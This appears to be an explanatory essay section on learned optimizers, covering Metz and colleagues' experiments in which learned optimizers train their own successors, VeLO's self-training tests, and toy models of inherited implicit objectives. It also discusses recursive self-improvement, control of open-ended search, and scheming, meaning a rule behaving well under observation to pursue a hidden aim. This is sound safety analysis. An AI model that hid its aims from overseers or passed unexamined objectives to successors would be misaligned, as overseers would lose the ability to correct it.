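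Suppose an input stays off throughout training, while the bias unit's weight rises by 3 because most answers are yes. Under the delta rule, the unused input keeps its small random weight, so switching it on later makes little difference. Under the variant, its weight has fallen by 3, so switching it on pushes the answer toward no and cancels everything the bias unit learned. Chalmers scored networks only on the examples they had trained on, so this difference could not affect which rule evolution selected.

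## Learned optimizers used to train learned optimizers

Hidden differences like the one between Chalmers' two rules would matter more if people used the selected rule to train further learning systems, including other update rules.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) includes learned learning rules in a plan for building general AI, which Clune roughly defines as AI at least as smart as humans. People would build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much as possible automatically, instead of designing each component by hand. The plan's three pillars are learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which the system learns. Clune thinks the second pillar could produce components such as neuromodulation and optimizers like Adam.

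Clune argues mainly from history. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones after about 2012, and he expects the same to happen to the machinery of machine learning. Evolution also shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence, though it took an enormous amount of computation. Clune thinks this path is more likely than hand design to produce general intelligence first, but he is very uncertain, and he expects the result to be a complex machine whose inner workings people don't understand.

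If the plan worked, learned rules would train the systems people use, and perhaps the next learned rules. A rule's implicit objective could then affect systems whose developers had never examined the rule. Researchers have tried only a small part of this plan, replacing Adam, the usual outer-loop optimizer, with a learned one.

### The first attempts

Meta-training changes the parameters $\theta$ of a new rule step by step, so it needs an update rule of its own:

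$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-U(\hat g_k,\dots;\phi)$$

Here $\hat g_k$ is the estimated gradient of the meta-objective after $k$ outer steps, and $\phi$ holds the parameters of the parent, the optimizer that does the training. Metz and colleagues compare this to a compiler compiling itself once it is complete enough.

In 2020, Metz and colleagues used the learned optimizer that had shown a bias towards small weights to train new learned optimizers from random parameters. To track progress, they repeatedly ran the new optimizers on 100 tasks for 10,000 steps each. The new optimizers improved about as quickly as ones trained with Adam at the better of two learning rates. This success was surprising because none of the original optimizer's roughly 6,000 meta-training tasks involved training an optimizer.

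The new optimizers improved for 10,000 outer steps and then got worse. The learned optimizer training them had been meta-trained on inner runs of 10,000 steps, so the longer run took it beyond its usual horizon. Metz and colleagues suggest that longer inner runs in meta-training might help.

The learned parent also needed the gradient clipping that Metz and colleagues had used when training with Adam, which limited every gradient entry to between −0.1 and 0.1. Without it, the parent made no progress. The researchers had expected the parent's own limits on its inputs to be enough.

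That learned optimizer had itself been trained with Adam. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) used no hand-designed optimizer. It started with a population of learned optimizers with random parameters and had them train one another. It coordinated them with population-based training, which runs several candidates side by side and replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones. The optimizers improved slowly at first and then faster, because better optimizers were also better at training optimizers.

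### Feedback in a rule that trains itself

A rule with one parameter shows how this feedback works. Suppose the rule is gradient descent and $\theta$ is its learning rate. A learning rate of 1 works best on the inner tasks, and the outer loss is $\tfrac12h(\theta-1)^2$, where $h$ is its curvature. If the rule also updates its own learning rate, each outer step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+h\,\theta\,(1-\theta)$$

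With $h=1$ and a starting value of 0.01, $\theta$ reaches 0.275 after five steps and 0.99997 after ten. An outer loop with a constant learning rate of 0.01 would have reached only 0.105 after ten steps.

With $h=3.5$, the same rule becomes unstable when it trains itself. Its learning rate rises to 0.74 after three steps and 1.41 after four, falls to −0.63 after five and −4.2 after six, and then diverges towards minus infinity. Gradient descent on this outer loss is stable only with a learning rate below about 0.57. The best rate for the inner tasks is higher than that, so improving on those tasks makes the rule unable to train itself stably. Using a population of rules offers some protection, since the outer process can discard a candidate that has started to diverge and copy one that hasn't.

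Freezing the parent removes the feedback but not the mismatch. A frozen parent with a learning rate of 1 would also diverge when $h=3.5$.

### VeLO's three tests

Metz and colleagues added the training of learned optimizers to VeLO's meta-training tasks, hoping that VeLO could later train its own successors. These tasks were small, with simple optimizers that trained networks for at most 100 steps and received at most eight inner runs per outer update.

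They then used the finished VeLO as a frozen parent to train new optimizers in three tests. In the first, each new optimizer had to learn to train only one small image classifier. The second used a mixture of four datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images, and the third repeated VeLO's own meta-training set-up on about 4,000 machines. In the table, "outer batch" means the number of inner runs used for each outer update.

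| Test | What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One task, gradients from evolution strategies | Simple optimizers, three set-ups | Matched or beat tuned Adam in two, diverged in one |
| One task, gradients from backpropagation | Simple optimizers, five set-ups | Matched or beat tuned Adam in all five, but less steadily |
| Four datasets | A simple optimizer | Matched tuned Adam |
| Four datasets, outer batch of 32 | VeLO's own design | Diverged |
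| Four datasets, outer batch of 128 | VeLO's own design | More stable, but behind well-tuned Adam |
| Full scale, outer batch of 20,480 | VeLO's own design | Improved at first, then diverged after 500 outer steps |
| Full scale, outer batch of 20,480 | The 2020 design | Kept improving over three days |

"Tuned Adam" here means Adam with a tuned learning rate. In the single-task tests with evolution strategies, a variant of AdamW with many more tuned settings still beat VeLO.

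Metz and colleagues suspected that noisy gradients caused the divergence on the four datasets, and the larger outer batch helped. But noise from small batches is unlikely to explain the full-scale failure, because each update there used 160 times as many inner runs, though the tasks were also more varied. They then suspected VeLO's hypernetwork, in which one network outputs the weights of another. No optimizer in VeLO's meta-training tasks had this structure, and neither did the 2020 design, which VeLO could train.

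The comparison is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it. Each full-scale result comes from a single run, because careful study would have required too much computation, and the two designs also differ in other ways. Even in the run that kept improving, the new optimizer got no further than matching tuned Adam on just over half of the evaluation tasks. Metz and colleagues concluded in 2022 that self-improving optimizers were not yet achievable.

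### Could a rule pass on its aim?

The safety argument about self-training has four steps:

1. An outer loop selects a rule because of its results.
2. Different aims could have produced the same results, and nobody knows which aim the rule has.
3. People use the rule outside the range of its meta-training, for example to train another rule.
4. The new rule inherits the aim, perhaps in an altered form, and may pass it on again.

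All the self-training experiments selected rules by their results. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would instead rewrite its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) explains that such proofs are generally impractical, so working systems test their rewrites, usually with a proxy metric.

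Selection remains even without an explicit outer loop. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) describes a neural network that modifies itself. The researchers give more computation to the versions that perform better. The network learned to solve simple control tasks and improved its own self-modifications. People still chose the measure of performance, but they had less direct influence over how the network changed.

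The 2020 parent optimizer's mild bias towards small weights is a real example of an objective that nobody specified. Nobody has published a test that would reveal a similar bias in VeLO.

Both parent optimizers were also used outside their meta-training range, where the experiments mostly support a different worry, that the parent becomes less competent. The new optimizers got worse or diverged, which looks like this kind of failure, and the outer loss made it obvious. Developers would discard such a rule, so it could not pass on much. But this protection depends on the parent being unreliable, and it would weaken as learned optimizers improved.

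Nobody has tested whether a learned optimizer passes its implicit objective on to another optimizer that it trains. This need not happen even when training goes well, because the first optimizer's bias applies to the new optimizer's parameters and not to the weights that the new optimizer will train. For example, a bias towards small parameters could just make the new optimizer take smaller steps.

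In other designs, the pull could survive. Suppose a new one-weight rule comes with built-in weight decay of strength $s$, and a learned parameter $r$ can cancel it:

$$\Delta w=-0.1\,\big[g+(s-r)\,w\big]$$

Let the outer loss be $\tfrac12(r-s)^2$, which is lowest when $r$ cancels the decay completely. A parent whose own pull has strength $p$ also pulls $r$ towards zero, so $r$ settles at $s/(1+p)$. The new rule is left with a pull of strength

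$$p'=s-\frac{s}{1+p}=\frac{s\,p}{1+p}$$

Our original one-weight rule has $p=0.5$. If $s=0.5$, its successor has a pull of 0.17, the next has 0.07, and the pull keeps shrinking toward zero. If $s=2$, the pull grows to 0.67, then 0.8, then 0.89, and approaches 1. A rule with a pull of 1 moves weights only halfway to the optimum. Gradient descent has no pull, so using it as the parent would give the new rule none for either value of $s$. The new rule's design therefore determines whether an inherited pull fades or grows over the generations.

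In this example, the problem would show up in the outer loss, because rules trained by gradient descent would score better. If every task had its optimum at zero, the pull toward zero would do no harm and could fail to show up in the comparison.

We could look for inheritance directly by taking the new optimizers from the 2020 experiment, before their decline, and running them on the loss $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ to see whether the weights drift along the line of solutions towards $(0,0)$. We would need to compare them with optimizers trained by Adam on the same tasks, since the tasks and the validation score might cause this drift whichever optimizer did the training. Only a consistent difference between the two groups would point to inheritance. Metz and colleagues compared the groups by outer loss, which can't show whether they differ in this way.

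### Controlling a search that produces learners

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, consider open-ended search, a broader kind of process that keeps producing new and varied systems, much as evolution does, without working towards one fixed target. They distinguish three things that can differ: the ideal objective (what people hope to get from the search), the explicit incentives (what the search rewards), and the agent incentives (what the resulting learners pursue).

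Evolution's explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, while hunger is an agent incentive. Hunger helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but it contributes to obesity where food is plentiful. The corresponding gap for a learned update rule is between its meta-objective and its implicit objective.

The gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is usually wider in open-ended search than in ordinary training. Researchers who want an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but if they hope open-ended search will produce general intelligence, they have to guess which pressures might lead to it. Clune's plan would have this problem, but the self-training experiments mostly avoided it by scoring each new optimizer on how well it trained networks.

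Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether people can constrain such a search so that its products are safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful. They compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study and publish anything, which speeds up discovery but spreads dangerous knowledge. The other controls what scientists work on and share, and may never invent the technology. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that a constraint may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep updating it.

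Ecoffet and colleagues also ask how predictable the outcomes are. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again from the start, human-level intelligence probably would not appear, and they consider the evidence on this mixed. Researchers could use self-training to run a small version of this experiment, training many rules from different random parameters with the same parent and checking whether they all end up with the same preferences. If they did, we could learn a lot about the rest by testing a few.

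Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether a gap between incentives is always bad. Humans use birth control and pursue art and justice instead of maximizing their number of descendants, and most people are glad that they do. Much safety research, including Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers, treats such a gap as a danger. A gap can turn out well by human standards, as this example shows, but those standards came from the same process that produced the gap, so the example gives little reason to expect that an artificial learner's aims would suit us.

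### Distorting training without scheming

A learned rule would be scheming if it behaved well under observation in order to pursue a hidden aim later. To do this, it would have to represent the people or process overseeing it, predict what would happen if they discovered its aim, and plan accordingly. VeLO receives gradients, weights, losses, tensor shapes and the fraction of training completed. It has learned to behave differently at different stages of a run, but none of these inputs describes its overseers, and there is no evidence that it models anything beyond the run.

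Such a rule could still distort what it trains. Suppose a model predicts $xu+yv$ from two inputs $u$ and $v$, and its only training example has $u=1$, $v=-1$ and a target of 0. The loss is then $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$. Starting from $(x,y)=(3,1)$, gradient descent with small steps ends at $(2,2)$, while a rule that also shrinks the weights ends at $(0,0)$. Both models fit the example perfectly, but for the new input $u=v=1$ the first predicts 4 and the second 0. The rule affects how the model behaves on new data without representing anything about that data.

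A rule that trained a far more capable model could affect it in the same way, and that model might be able to plan even though the rule could not. But it would be hard for a rule like VeLO to give the model a particular goal, because VeLO applies the same parameters to every tensor and has no information about what any weight does. General biases, such as a tendency toward small weights, are much more plausible.

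This reassurance depends on keeping the rule separate from the model. In 1993, Schmidhuber described a self-referential network, which changes its own weights and receives errors or rewards as inputs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests that large general-purpose models might eventually become modifiable in a similar way. The system that changed the weights would then have whatever knowledge of the world the model had, including knowledge of its own training. In the AI-led research that AI companies reported in 2026, models instead write code and run experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* treats such agents separately from learned optimizers.
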